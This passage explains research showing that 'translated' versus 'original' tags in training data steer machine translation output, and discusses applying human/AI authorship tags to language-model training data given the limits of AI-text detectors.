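Machine translation provides the clearest evidence that a label for the type of author can control a model's writing. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than text originally written in the same language. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell the two apart, using machine translations as examples of translated text. They then used the classifier to tag the training data of a translation model. After training, they could give the model the same English sentence with either tag.

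The tag changed the output. Raters found the French version more fluent with the "original" tag in 30.7% of cases and with the "translated" tag in 24.2%, and the rest were ties. Agreement between raters was low, so the preference is uncertain, but the outputs also differed on an automatic score, from 0 to 100, for overlap with reference translations. The "original" tag lowered this score from 44.6 to 41.5 in French, and lowered the average across the German tests from 36.0 to 28.3.

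A translation model can also learn to infer such a tag. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a French-English model had to predict each sentence's original language before translating it. It labeled 89.4% of originally French test sentences as French, but it also gave that label to 51% of the sentences that people had translated into French. Its average accuracy across the two kinds was 69%, well above chance. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) found that tags helped a translation model distinguish synthetic from natural training data, and that separate tags for different kinds of synthetic data could help further.

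These labels work because developers attached them to the training data consistently. Web pages rarely state whether a human or an AI wrote them, but developers could tag a language model's training documents that way, then use the human tag when they want the model to write as a human would.

The tags wouldn't have to be perfect. In the French experiment, the classifier had an F1 of only 0.81 on human translations, and the tags still changed the model's output. But a detector would probably tag most base-model text as human, because Pangram and GPTZero rate such text as almost certainly human. The model would then learn that the human tag also covers the AI text that is hardest to recognize, so using the tag would do little to rule out an AI author who writes like a person.
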